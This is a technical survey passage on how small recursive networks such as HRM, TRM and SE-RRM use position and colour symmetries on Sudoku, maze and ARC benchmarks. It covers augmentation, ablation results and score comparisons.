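To write this down, let *D* be the demonstrations, *x* the test input, *F* an ideal solver and *ρ* a recolouring:

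*F*(*ρ*(*D*), *ρ*(*x*)) = *ρ*(*F*(*D*, *x*))

The formula applies *ρ* to the demonstrations as well as to the test input. Here is what happens to the exchange task when red becomes green and blue becomes yellow:

| Version | Demonstrations | Test input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red-black-blue → blue-black-red; red-red-blue → blue-blue-red | blue-black-black | red-black-black |
| Everything recoloured | green-black-yellow → yellow-black-green; green-green-yellow → yellow-yellow-green | yellow-black-black | green-black-black |
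| Only the test input recoloured | same as the original | yellow-black-black | yellow-black-black |

In the last version, the demonstrations give no reason to change yellow, let alone to turn it green, so the most natural answer leaves the row unchanged. An experimenter who expected the original answer in new colours, green-black-black, would mark this sensible answer wrong.

If the rule had been to reverse the row, recolouring only the test input would have been harmless, since black-black-yellow is correct either way. This kind of recolouring is therefore safe for rules that don't refer to a specific colour, and usually unsafe for rules that do.

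*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes an ARC task in which grey lines divide a black grid into regions, each with one coloured cell at its centre. The solver has to fill each region with a colour that depends on that cell. Blue gives pink, red gives orange, green gives cyan and yellow gives purple. A person can read these four pairs off the demonstrations. In ARC's files, however, blue, red, green and yellow are the numbers 1 to 4, and pink, orange, cyan and purple are 6 to 9, so a program could solve the task by adding five. Randomly recolouring the whole task would usually remove that shortcut without changing anything a person relies on.

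Sudoku is simpler because its rules treat all digits alike. Relabelling the digits of a test puzzle relabels its solution in the same way, even if the training puzzles stay unchanged. A maze is more like an ARC task. If the numbers for wall and floor were swapped only in the test mazes, a trained network would look for routes through the walls. Swapping them in the training mazes too would not affect how well a network learns from random weights, because it uses the numbers only to look up vectors. In this respect, Maze-Hard resembles one large ARC task with 1,000 demonstrations.

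The names of positions matter just as little. Suppose someone scrambled the 81 cells of every Sudoku in the same way, in both training and testing. A person would find the result unreadable, but a network with a separate learned vector for each position would do just as well as before, because it already has to learn from examples which cells share a row, column or box. The rotary encoding in HRM and TRM would be less useful, because distances in the scrambled grid would no longer correspond closely to rows and columns.

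### How networks represent colour

HRM and TRM look up a vector for each symbol, and these vectors are unrelated when training starts. What the network learns about 3s therefore does not automatically apply to 7s. It has to learn from examples that the digits are interchangeable, which is one reason for training on relabelled copies of the puzzles.

Pellizzoni and Weber calculate how much less a network has to learn if its design guarantees this symmetry. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to relabel the digits, but some of them produce a grid that rearranging the cells could also produce. At most 648 relabellings can do this, which leaves at least 362,880 / 648 = 560 versions that differ by more than a rearrangement of cells. A network that treats all digits alike has to learn only one of them.

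If two digits were missing from the clues, such a network would have to give both the same score in every cell, and could be unable to place them. This can't happen in a puzzle with a single solution, because its clues always include at least eight of the nine digits. If two were missing, exchanging them in the solution would produce a second solution.

Swapping colours consistently throughout an ARC task gives an equally valid task, but the rule within a task often treats specific colours differently. A network that always treated all colours equally would therefore be too constrained. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* describes a network that starts by treating colours equally but can treat them differently by using a label learned for each task.

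Liao and Gu handle the same problem differently. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and trains only on the task it has to solve. They assume that a task is equally likely to appear in any colours and any orientation, so they built the network to favour none. The network has to store extra information to represent a rule that treats colours differently, and the training objective penalises every bit of it.

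In "Color the Boxes", the network had most of the right colours in the right boxes after 350 training steps. Liao and Gu found that it had stored a table matching colours to directions. There are 24 ways to match four known colours to four directions, so specifying one takes about 4.6 bits.

Liao and Gu list as a limitation that CompressARC could not handle tasks that match colours to other colours. Swapping red and blue is one such rule. This limitation probably arises because each of the network's internal tables has at most one dimension for colour, so a table can pair colours with directions but not with other colours.

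### The changes that preserve each puzzle

| Puzzle | Changes of position | Changes of symbols | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 3,359,232 rearrangements | 362,880 relabellings | none |
| Maze | 8 rotations and reflections | exchange of start and goal | any shortest path counts as correct |
| ARC task | 8 rotations and reflections | 3,628,800 recolourings, or 362,880 if black stays black | the same change in every grid of the task |

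Each count includes the option of changing nothing, except that the maze has only one real exchange of symbols.

The Sudoku figure comes from the structure of the grid. The three rows that run through the same blocks can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways. There are three such groups, which can themselves be ordered in six ways, so the rows have 6⁴ arrangements. The columns also have 6⁴. Reflecting the grid along a diagonal, so that rows become columns, doubles the combined total to 2 × 6⁸ = 3,359,232, which already includes rotations. Multiplying by the 9! ways to relabel the digits gives 9! × 2 × 6⁸ = 1,218,998,108,160 changes that turn any valid Sudoku into another valid one.

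That gives many extra training examples, but it is a tiny share of the arrangements that attention without positional encoding would treat as equivalent. Of the roughly 5.8 × 10¹²⁰ ways to rearrange 81 cells, only about 3.4 million keep every valid grid valid.

Mazes can be changed in far fewer ways without altering the problem. Swapping two rows would break corridors, because a route depends on which cells touch. Of the 24 ways to permute wall, floor, start and goal, only leaving them unchanged and swapping start and goal preserve the problem. The swap works because a shortest route consists of the same cells in both directions. Combined with the eight rotations and reflections, these two permutations give 16 versions of each maze.

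All 16 transformations preserve the set of shortest paths, but not necessarily the stored path, because the tie-breaking order stays the same when the maze is rotated. Xie and Smidt would call this explicit symmetry breaking, since the labels themselves follow an asymmetric rule. A network that is equivariant under rotation can't reproduce such labels in every orientation.

Even without a stored path, a maze can have more symmetry than any of its answers. If a maze is its own mirror image along a diagonal, and the start and goal lie on that diagonal, a shortest route has to leave the diagonal on one side, so its mirror image is a different route of the same length. A reflection-equivariant network must mark both routes or neither. Xie and Smidt call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, where the rule is symmetric but each answer is not. Their simplest example is the curve *x*⁴ − 2*x*² + 1,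 which has its lowest points at 1 and −1. An equivariant network can output neither point and returns their average, 0, where the curve has a peak. Mazes with one shortest path, as in Maze-Unique, avoid both difficulties.

Wang and colleagues treat rotations, reflections and recolourings of ARC grids as harmless, and they also shift the grids. Moving a whole grid within the empty space that pads it to 30×30 is safe. Shifting the contents inside a grid is riskier, because a rule may depend on the distance from an edge.

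The number of distinct recolourings depends on how many colours a task uses. If black stays as it is, the exchange task has 9 × 8 = 72 versions, since red can become any of nine colours and blue any of the remaining eight. A task that uses all ten colours has 362,880 versions.

Black is usually the background, so Liao and Gu leave it out of their colour symmetry. In *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train one network to tell black cells from coloured ones and another to choose the colours. Logically, black is no different from the other colours. Swapping black and red throughout a task puts the objects on a red background but leaves the rule just as clear. But a solver trained on thousands of black backgrounds may have learned to treat black as empty space. Liao and Gu's assumption that all colours are equally likely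 therefore holds at best for the other nine colours.

Rules with a direction raise the same issue. In the invented task from the beginning, coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns. If we rotate the whole task 90 degrees clockwise, the demonstrations show cells sliding to the left edge, and the task still has one clear rule. If we rotate only the test input, the cells must still drop to the bottom, so the old answer rotated by 90 degrees is wrong.

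A network can respect rotations and still represent such a rule. CompressARC performs each directional operation, such as a shift by one cell, in all eight directions and stores the results separately. Rotating the grid swaps these results around, and the information stored for the task determines which of them to use. Here too, Liao and Gu had to avoid building in too much symmetry. By default, their network treated the eight directions as interchangeable, which would allow 8! = 40,320 permutations instead of eight and lose the fact that up is opposite to down. They therefore added a layer in which the effect of one direction on another depends on the angle between them.

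As with black, logically equivalent versions of a task are not always equally easy. A solver that has learned to expect loose objects to fall may need more evidence to infer a rule that moves them left.

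## What small puzzle-trained networks rely on

HRM and TRM start from random weights and train only on grids, so all their information about positions and colours comes from their design or from those grids. They also take little compute to train, which makes it practical to test their parts separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on Sudoku in under 36 hours on a single graphics processor, and several groups have retrained these networks with one part changed to find out which parts matter.

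### One block, applied many times

TRM is the simpler of the two. For every cell it holds three vectors: *x* for the input symbol, *y* for the current answer and *z*, the hidden state, for intermediate results. A block of two layers updates them like this:

```
repeat 3 times:
    repeat 6 times:  z ← block(x + y + z)
    y ← block(y + z)
turn y into a grid
```

The sum includes *x* only when the block updates *z*, and this difference is enough for one set of weights to learn to update both *y* and *z*. Each stage applies the two-layer block 21 times, which makes 42 layers. TRM runs up to 16 stages on each puzzle, or up to 672 layers in total, and each stage starts from the *y* and *z* of the one before.

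During training, the program uses deep supervision, which means it compares the grid with the correct solution after every stage and adjusts the weights straight away. Tracing each error back through the computation to make these adjustments takes a lot of memory, so TRM traces it only through the last of the three repeats and never into an earlier stage. The network learns to improve whatever unfinished answer it starts from, but it isn't trained to make one stage prepare for the next.

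A second output estimates whether the current grid is completely correct. In training, the program moves to another puzzle once this estimate is high enough. HRM, which has a similar halting rule, averaged fewer than two stages per Sudoku. In testing, both networks run all 16 stages.

HRM has two separate blocks of four layers each. The fast block runs twice for every run of the slow one, and a stage consists of two such cycles. Wang and colleagues modelled this hierarchy on brain regions that work at different speeds. They traced errors back through only the last run of each block. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the vectors have stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM stops long before they do. On Sudoku, TRM solved 56.5% of puzzles with HRM's shortcut and 87.4% when training traced errors through a full repeat, the largest effect of any change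 in those experiments. Enlarging the network lowered the score, to 82.4% with separate blocks for the two jobs and to 79.5% with four layers instead of two, probably because 1,000 puzzles are too few to keep a larger network from overfitting.

| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
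| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM with a fixed-position layer | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

TRM's best-known scores are 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. They come from two versions of the network, and the version that does best on Sudoku solves no mazes. The ARC scores are for the public evaluation tasks, with two answers allowed.

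Later networks have improved on all of these results. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents InfiLoop, a network with 7 million weights built on TRM. InfiLoop solves 97.9% of the Sudokus, 87.4% of the mazes, 49.1% of ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% of ARC-AGI-2. The same paper lists a 27-million-weight network that scores 93.1% on Maze-Hard. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) surveys recent work and includes a score of 99.90% on Sudoku-Extreme, from a network that Drozdova and colleagues trained to remove noise from a solution step by step.

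Shakhvalieva and colleagues reported the highest ARC-AGI-1 score of this group, 59.5%. Their 98.41% on Sudoku should not be ranked with the other Sudoku scores, because they trained on the full training collection instead of 1,000 puzzles. URM's developers reported that their recurrent network scored at least 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with one answer per task. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained a smaller URM, it scored 5.83% with one answer and 7.50% with two, so scores from different groups may not be directly comparable.

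TRM has few weights but uses a lot of computation. Shakhvalieva and colleagues calculate that one TRM stage takes as much computation as 5.25 passes through an ordinary eight-layer transformer, so 16 stages equal 84 passes. On ARC, TRM repeats this for a thousand versions of each test input.

### A learned label in place of the demonstrations

HRM and TRM never receive an ARC task's demonstrations and test input together, as a person solving the task would. The training program turns every demonstration pair into a separate example, so the network's only inputs are one input grid at a time and the puzzle identifier, a vector that it looks up in a table and puts in front of the grid's tokens. Training adjusts this vector along with the weights.

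In the invented task where red and blue change places, the network would receive red-black-blue with the task's vector and learn to output blue-black-red. It would also train on red-red-blue with the same vector. At test time, it would receive blue-black-black with that vector. The grid alone does not determine the answer, so training must have stored the rule in the vector or in weights that respond to it.

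If the program makes a green and yellow copy of the task, the copy gets its own vector, because the identifier encodes the recolouring as well as the task. Nothing in the network's design marks the two versions as the same task, so the network can learn to treat them alike only through training.

This makes the table of identifiers very large. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 6.8 million weights in TRM's network and 448.7 million numbers in its table. At 512 numbers per vector, the table holds 876,406 vectors, or about 900 for each task. The usual figure of 7 million excludes the table, so training has far more room to store information about individual tasks than that figure suggests. Including the table brings the total to about 455 million, but TRM is not a network of that size in the ordinary sense, because each prediction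 uses only one vector from the table.

Before augmentation, the training set has 3,988 grid pairs from 960 tasks. The tasks are the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which the network will be tested. Training uses only the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks, not the answers to their 419 test inputs.

Every ARC solver may use the demonstrations, so training on them is allowed. However, the network can't attempt a new task until further training has given it a vector for that task. *How to Train Your HRM* says training on the evaluation tasks is necessary for this reason, since each task involves an entirely new transformation. According to Neri and colleagues, the scores measure how well a network predicts unseen outputs for tasks it has trained on, not how well it handles unseen tasks.

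At test time, the program makes 1,000 rotated, reflected and recoloured variants of the test input, each with its own identifier. The network answers each variant, then the program reverses the changes and takes the two most common grids as the final answers. On Sudoku and mazes, HRM and TRM answer each puzzle only once.

### Where the ARC scores come from

In August 2025, ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks that its developers could not have seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that, after training on the demonstrations of these tasks, HRM solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The drop from about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks is not strong evidence of overfitting, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and, with 100 tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of almost five points.

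ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. Replacing the two blocks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five points, even though the transformer was untuned and used less computation. With a single stage, the two versions scored the same.

The number of stages mattered much more. Going from one stage to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit comes from using more stages in training. A network trained with up to 16 stages but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites a score of 19% for HRM with a single stage, close to the 21% of Wang and colleagues' plain transformer. So most of HRM's advantage over that transformer probably came from the repeated stages, and little from the hierarchy.

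HRM also gained little from training on tasks other than the ones it was tested on. When ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 evaluation tasks, it still solved 31%, compared with 41% after training on all 960. ARC Prize concluded that HRM works much like Liao and Gu's CompressARC, which trains only on the task it has to solve. ARC Prize expected HRM to drop to around CompressARC's 21% if trained on one task at a time, but did not run that experiment.

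Using 300 augmented variants per task worked almost as well as using 1,000, and using 30 came within 4% of the best score. The variants helped more in training than in voting.

Several groups have since confirmed that the hierarchy is unnecessary. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate blocks with the same total number of weights, and neither was better across all their puzzles. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) goes further with a network that passes one state through two layers in random order. The network solved 87.22% of the Sudokus, about as many as TRM, but without deep supervision it memorised its training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

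It is unclear why TRM needs both *y* and *z*. With only one of them, the accuracy of Jolicoeur-Martineau's network fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, supposedly because it had to store its answer and its intermediate results in the same place. Glass and colleagues found that such a network reached over 99% accuracy on its training Sudokus but only 52.5% to 57.4% on the test, which looks more like overfitting. They built a network with a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and let it read the answer only from the slow ones. It beat their TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1. The experiment shows that two separate states and nested loops are unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation, because the slow numbers still do a similar job to *y*.

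Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, took apart the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify its scores. They ran it on the 400 public evaluation tasks and counted only one final answer:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 variants with a vote | 40.00% |
| Original grid only, one pass | 29.25% |
| 1,000 variants, first recursion step only | 38.25% |
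| 1,000 variants, four recursion steps | 40.50% |
| 1,000 variants, blank identifier | 0.00% |
| 1,000 variants, random wrong identifiers | 0.00% |

The vote added 10.75 points, while the recursion steps after the first added about two. Running more steps than in training made no difference. So the trained network gets most of its ARC result in one step, and the repeated block seems to matter mainly during training. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that most ARC tasks need only a few transformations.

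Roye-Azar and colleagues measured the 10.75-point gain by comparing 1,000 votes with a single pass. ARC Prize, which had called the effect of voting limited, compared larger and smaller pools of votes. Both results could be right if the first few dozen votes produce most of the gain.

### What a score of zero without the identifier means

Even a network that had learned every rule perfectly would score about zero with a blank or wrong identifier, because the demonstrations can influence the answer only through the identifier. Blanking it is like covering up the demonstrations: a person who saw only blue-black-black would not know whether to reverse the row, exchange red and blue or do something else. A wrong identifier is worse, since it points to a different task's rule. The two zeros therefore do not show that TRM had memorised its answers and used the identifier to look them up.

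TRM also could not have memorised the answers, because they were never in its training data. To solve 40% of the tasks, it had to apply something it learned from a few demonstrations to a new grid.

The zeros show that TRM relies on what it learned in training and does not work out the rule from the test input. How general the stored rules are remains open, because blanking the identifier can't test that. A better test would keep the correct identifier and supply many new inputs for the same task, such as grids with more objects or with objects in different positions. TRM should solve most of these if it has stored a rule, but if it has stored something closer to the particular demonstrations, its accuracy should fall as the inputs become less similar to those demonstrations.

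Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works as a key to a stored program that the shared block carries out. They present this as a hypothesis because they examined only the inputs and outputs of a single trained copy. They also write that the evaluation identifiers do not occur in training, which can't be true of the vectors TRM uses, because an untrained identifier would be no more useful than a random one.

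### Reasoning or guessing on Sudoku

Sudoku has no task-specific rules to store in an identifier, and repetition matters more. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer after each step and thought the process resembled a depth-first search, in which a solver tries a digit, follows the consequences and goes back when they lead to a contradiction. In mazes, HRM seemed to try several paths at once and then drop the bad ones. Wang and colleagues did not claim to have identified the algorithm.

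Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined HRM's behaviour on Sudoku more closely and came to a different view. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly with each stage, but on a single puzzle it usually drops a little, stays flat for many stages, and then either suddenly falls to zero or never does. This suggests that HRM isn't gradually ruling out digits, since that should make the error on each puzzle shrink bit by bit.

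HRM also made mistakes on nearly finished puzzles, with only one row or one cell blank. It sometimes reached the solution and then changed it to something wrong, and it never solved some puzzles with a single blank cell. It kept a correct answer to these puzzles only about 75% of the time. It could also overwrite the clues, because nothing in the design forces it to copy them.

A person who can solve a hard Sudoku can also fill in the last cell of a grid. HRM seems to fail at this because it trained only on very hard puzzles, and a grid with 80 clues is unlike any of them. When Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared, and the score on the regular test rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original failures may therefore not mean that HRM never learned the rules.

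Another explanation for the flat stretches is that HRM's hidden state often settles at a point that corresponds to a wrong grid, and further stages keep returning it there. In one example, Ren and Liu counted conflicts, meaning repeated digits within rows, columns and blocks. The wrong grid had fewer conflicts than the grids around it, so any small change added conflicts, even though the correct solution had none. They don't claim that HRM minimises conflicts, but it behaves a bit like a solver that does.

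Ren and Liu therefore gave the network more chances at a better starting point. They relabelled the digits of each test puzzle in nine ways, ran HRM on every version and took a vote among the runs that halted. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 55.0% to 73.2%. A similar vote among ten copies of the network saved at different points in training gave 64.2%. With both votes and the easier training puzzles, HRM solved 96.9%.

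Whether HRM solved a puzzle often depended on how the digits were labelled, even though it had trained on many relabelled copies of each puzzle. If it had fully learned that the digits are interchangeable, its answers would have been the same up to relabelling, and the vote would have changed nothing.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, because extra attempts should matter less to a system that reasons. The word "guessing" somewhat understates what HRM does. Filling 50 or more blank cells at random would practically never give the right answer, so each attempt must use a lot of information about the constraints. Extra attempts can also help ordinary search programs, which sometimes get stuck and do better after a restart. The evidence does count against the idea that HRM works step by step towards the answer and recognises when it has reached it.

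Li and colleagues found a related weakness in TRM, which can lose a correct solution if it keeps updating its answer. They ran the attention version for 72 updates on each Sudoku, which took 1,872 layers, almost three times as many as TRM normally uses. Its score peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates, or 468 layers, and then fell to 58.1%. In 19.7% of cases, TRM no longer had the correct solution 36 updates after first reaching it. InfiLoop avoids this by keeping a weighted average of its earlier states and learning how much each new result should change it. It reached 90.9% over the same 72 updates, and every puzzle it had solved was still solved 36 updates later.

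Not every study finds this decline. Glass and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which TRM solved more hard Sudokus the longer it ran. Whether a network keeps a correct solution through extra updates probably depends on how it was trained.

### Tests outside the training range

The test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard are new, but they come from the same source as the training puzzles, so a network could do well by learning regularities that hold only for puzzles from that source. Shakhvalieva and colleagues therefore designed two further tests in which some of the test problems differ from the training problems in a known way.

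The first uses the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and a fixed rule determines its next state from its eight neighbours. The network gets a starting pattern and a number of steps, and must output the grid after that many steps. Some test problems use new patterns, and others go 1, 2, 3 or 10 steps beyond what the network saw for that pattern in training.

In the second test, the network gets between three and eight digits and the value of a calculation, and has to fill in the missing operators. The notation puts each operator after the numbers it applies to. For 3 4 ? 5 ? and the value 35, the answer is + and ×, because (3 + 4) × 5 = 35. The training problems have values from 0 to 101. The harder test problems have values from 102 to 201, and no test problem uses a set of digits that occurs in training.

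| Network | Game of Life, familiar range | Game of Life, outside it | Arithmetic, familiar range | Arithmetic, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without repetition | 8.17% | 7.54% | 78.50% | 7.49% |
| HRM | 5.00% | 0.30% | 92.00% | 13.80% |
| TRM | 7.11% | 7.14% | 98.80% | 36.20% |
| URM | 55.42% | 55.26% | 95.60% | 28.50% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 66.08% | 65.80% | 96.34% | 71.16% |

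In arithmetic, HRM and TRM solved nearly all problems within the range they were trained on but failed on most outside it, even though the operators work the same way there. TRM still did far better than the transformer without a repeated block, so repetition may have helped it learn something more general.

The Game of Life results are harder to interpret. URM and the new network score almost as well outside the training range as within it, possibly because they apply the rule once for every step. But a network that did this would be expected to make more mistakes over longer stretches, and one run of the new network scored 64.04% both one step and ten steps beyond the range. Nearly all the improvement in that run also came in the first few stages. Small patterns often die out or settle into a short cycle, so many of the later grids may be no harder to predict than the earlier ones.

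In the most informative comparison, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained the same arithmetic network design eight times, changing only how far back training traced the errors. One version scored 99.54% inside the familiar range and 7.93% outside it, while another scored 96.34% and 71.16%. The first would have scored slightly higher on an ordinary test, which covers only the familiar range. Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard have only ordinary tests, so a high score on them doesn't show whether a network has learned a solution that also works on less familiar puzzles.

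The 71.16% is probably a little high. Shakhvalieva and colleagues chose this version because it did best outside the range, and they trained each version only once. HRM and TRM were not selected in a comparable way.

They also tried to train one network on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together, whereas HRM and TRM are trained separately for each benchmark. The joint network scored 28.22% on arithmetic and less than 0.1% on the Game of Life. It solved no Sudokus and no mazes, even though it predicted 87.5% of the maze tokens correctly. Training ended after 300 of the planned 2,000 rounds, so the network might have done better with more training.

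## Experiments that build position and colour rules into the network

HRM and TRM have to learn from examples that digits are interchangeable and that the cell directly below another comes one grid width later in the sequence. Several groups have instead built facts like these into a network. Comparing such a network with an ordinary one can show how much building in these facts matters, provided that the two differ little otherwise. Often they differ in many other ways, including their size and how long they train on each puzzle.

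### A slot for every symbol in every cell

Freinschlag and colleagues describe SE-RRM, a recurrent reasoning model from 2026, in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*. The model has the symmetry between digits or colours built in. It keeps TRM's repeated updates but changes how the network represents a grid.

TRM holds one vector per cell and looks up a different starting vector for each digit. SE-RRM holds one vector for every combination of cell and symbol, so a Sudoku cell has ten slots, nine for the digits and one for "blank". If the cell contains a 3, its slot for 3 starts with a learned vector **d** and its other slots start with zeros. All digits share the same **d**, and only the blank symbol has a vector of its own, **s**. Three cells of a 4×4 puzzle would look like this:

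| Cell contains | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Blank slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | **d** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | **d** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **s** |

Exchanging 1 and 3 throughout the puzzle swaps two columns of this table and changes nothing else.

The network then applies attention in two ways. Attention over positions compares a cell's slot for 4 with the slots for 4 in all other cells, which lets the network detect that a row already has a 4. The same weights serve every digit, so what the network learns about 4s also applies to 7s. Attention over symbols compares the slots within one cell, so strong evidence for a 4 can count against a 7. It has no information about which slot belongs to which digit, so reordering the digits only reorders the results. The network does encode each cell's position, based on row and column. Finally, it turns each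 slot into a single score and outputs the symbol with the highest one.

For ARC, the task's label allows SE-RRM to treat colours differently. The label has one vector per colour, which the network adds to that colour's slot in every cell, whereas TRM places a single label vector in front of the grid. SE-RRM's colour vectors are identical when training begins, but training can make them differ.

The extra slots raise the number of comparisons in attention from *I*² to *I*²*K* + *K*²*I*, where *I* is the number of positions and *K* the number of symbols. For a Sudoku with ten symbols, the number rises from 6,561 to 73,710, or about 11 times as many. SE-RRM compensates in part by having only 2 million weights, compared with TRM's 7 million. But it applies them to ten times as many vectors, so by a rough count each stage still takes about three times as much computation as in TRM. The design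 would be impractical for problems with far more symbols than positions.

### Sudoku with interchangeable digits

Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three networks on 9×9 puzzles only and also tested them on other sizes:

| Network | 9×9 solved | 4×4 solved | 4×4 blank cells correct | 16×16 solved | 16×16 blank cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 63.53% | 0% | 29.19% | cannot run | cannot run |
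| TRM | 71.94% | 0% | 45.88% | cannot run | cannot run |
| SE-RRM | 93.73% | 95.46% | 99.15% | 0% | 51.95% |

The table shows the version of TRM with attention because the fixed-position version works for only one grid size. The fixed-position version scored 87.4%, which reduces SE-RRM's lead from 22 points to six.

SE-RRM also needs fewer stages than TRM. It solved 77.31% of the 9×9 puzzles after four stages, while TRM took 64 stages to reach 77.86%. Even if each SE-RRM stage takes three times as much computation as a TRM stage, SE-RRM reaches about the same accuracy with roughly a fifth of the total computation. After 128 stages, SE-RRM had solved 98.84% of the puzzles and TRM 79.78%.

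Freinschlag and colleagues conclude from the scores of zero on 4×4 puzzles that HRM and TRM had not learned the rules of Sudoku. But the test changes the size of the grid as well as the number of digits. HRM and TRM encode a cell's place in the sequence, so the cell below was always nine places later in training and is four places later in a 4×4 grid. They might have failed for this reason even if they had learned that digits are interchangeable. SE-RRM encodes rows and columns separately, so two cells in the same column have the same horizontal coordinate at any grid size. A version of SE-RRM with one-dimensional positions did well on 9×9 puzzles, and testing it on 4×4 puzzles would show how much of the gap between SE-RRM and the other two models comes from position encoding.

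HRM and TRM have no vectors for the numbers above 9 that larger grids use, whereas SE-RRM only needs more slots. SE-RRM solved none of the 216 puzzles of size 16×16, but it filled 51.95% of the blank cells correctly, compared with 6.25% for random guessing among 16 numbers. On 42 puzzles of size 25×25, it filled 31.49% correctly, compared with 4% for guessing. Some of what it learned evidently carries over to larger grids, though not enough to complete one.

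These comparisons are more interesting if HRM and TRM trained on relabelled digits, but Freinschlag and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they did. They write that they made 1,000 variants of each training puzzle, as HRM and TRM do, but say in their conclusion that none of the compared networks relied on extensive relabelling in Sudoku. The conclusion does not match the original procedures. Wang and colleagues list digit permutations among their changes to HRM's puzzles, and the program that prepares the dataset randomly relabels the digits and shuffles the rows and columns anew for every variant. Jolicoeur-Martineau describes TRM's variants as 1,000 shuffles per puzzle that respect the rules of Sudoku.

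If Freinschlag and colleagues followed these procedures, HRM and TRM were given each puzzle under about a thousand labellings and still did much worse than SE-RRM. That would fit Ren and Liu's finding that HRM's success on a puzzle often depended on how its digits were labelled. Ren and Liu's vote over relabelled copies would not improve SE-RRM's results.

### How much of the gain comes from symmetry

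SE-RRM also differs from TRM in its training. It has no learned halting rule and moves on to another puzzle at random, with a 5% chance after each stage. With a limit of 16 stages, that works out at about 11 stages per puzzle, compared with fewer than two for HRM. Freinschlag and colleagues tried several combinations of network and settings:

| Network | Training settings | Positions | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
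|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | TRM's | one-dimensional | 71.9% | 85.3% |
| TRM | TRM's, with random stopping | one-dimensional | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| TRM | SE-RRM's | two-dimensional | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| SE-RRM | TRM's, with random stopping | one-dimensional | 68.4% | 80.1% |
| SE-RRM | SE-RRM's | one-dimensional | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| SE-RRM | SE-RRM's | two-dimensional | 93.7% | 88.8% |

When both networks used TRM's settings with random stopping, TRM's share of Sudokus solved was 11 percentage points higher than SE-RRM's. With SE-RRM's settings, TRM solved none and trailed by 94 points. TRM can reach 79.4%, so its score of zero suggests that its training broke down, and the 94-point gap doesn't measure the effect of symmetry either. SE-RRM's best score is 16 points higher than TRM's.

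A better test of symmetry compares SE-RRM with a version in which every digit has its own starting vector. This version solved 89.7% of the Sudokus, compared with 93.7% for the symmetric one. It can still learn to treat digits alike, and it keeps the separate slots and the attention over symbols, with the same weights for every digit. Since it is ten points ahead of the best TRM in the table, most of SE-RRM's lead must come from those features or from its settings. Exact symmetry accounts for about four points, and that figure is uncertain. With over 420,000 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles hardly affects the score, but training again could easily change it somewhat.

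### Mazes, where symbols have roles

In mazes, a wall and a start point are not interchangeable, so Freinschlag and colleagues gave each symbol its own vector. This version solved 88.8% of the mazes, while the version with a shared vector solved 0%.

The 88.8% is three and a half points above TRM's score. With 1,000 test mazes, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Colour symmetry can't be the cause because this version doesn't have it. Freinschlag and colleagues suggest that the larger representation or the additional attention explains the gap. Two-dimensional positions also seem to help, since SE-RRM dropped to 78.3% without them.

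A difference in training data may also have contributed. SE-RRM was trained on the original mazes only, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau reports using eight rotations and reflections of each maze. The paths in the rotated and reflected copies don't follow the tie-breaking order of the test mazes, which could lower a network's score.

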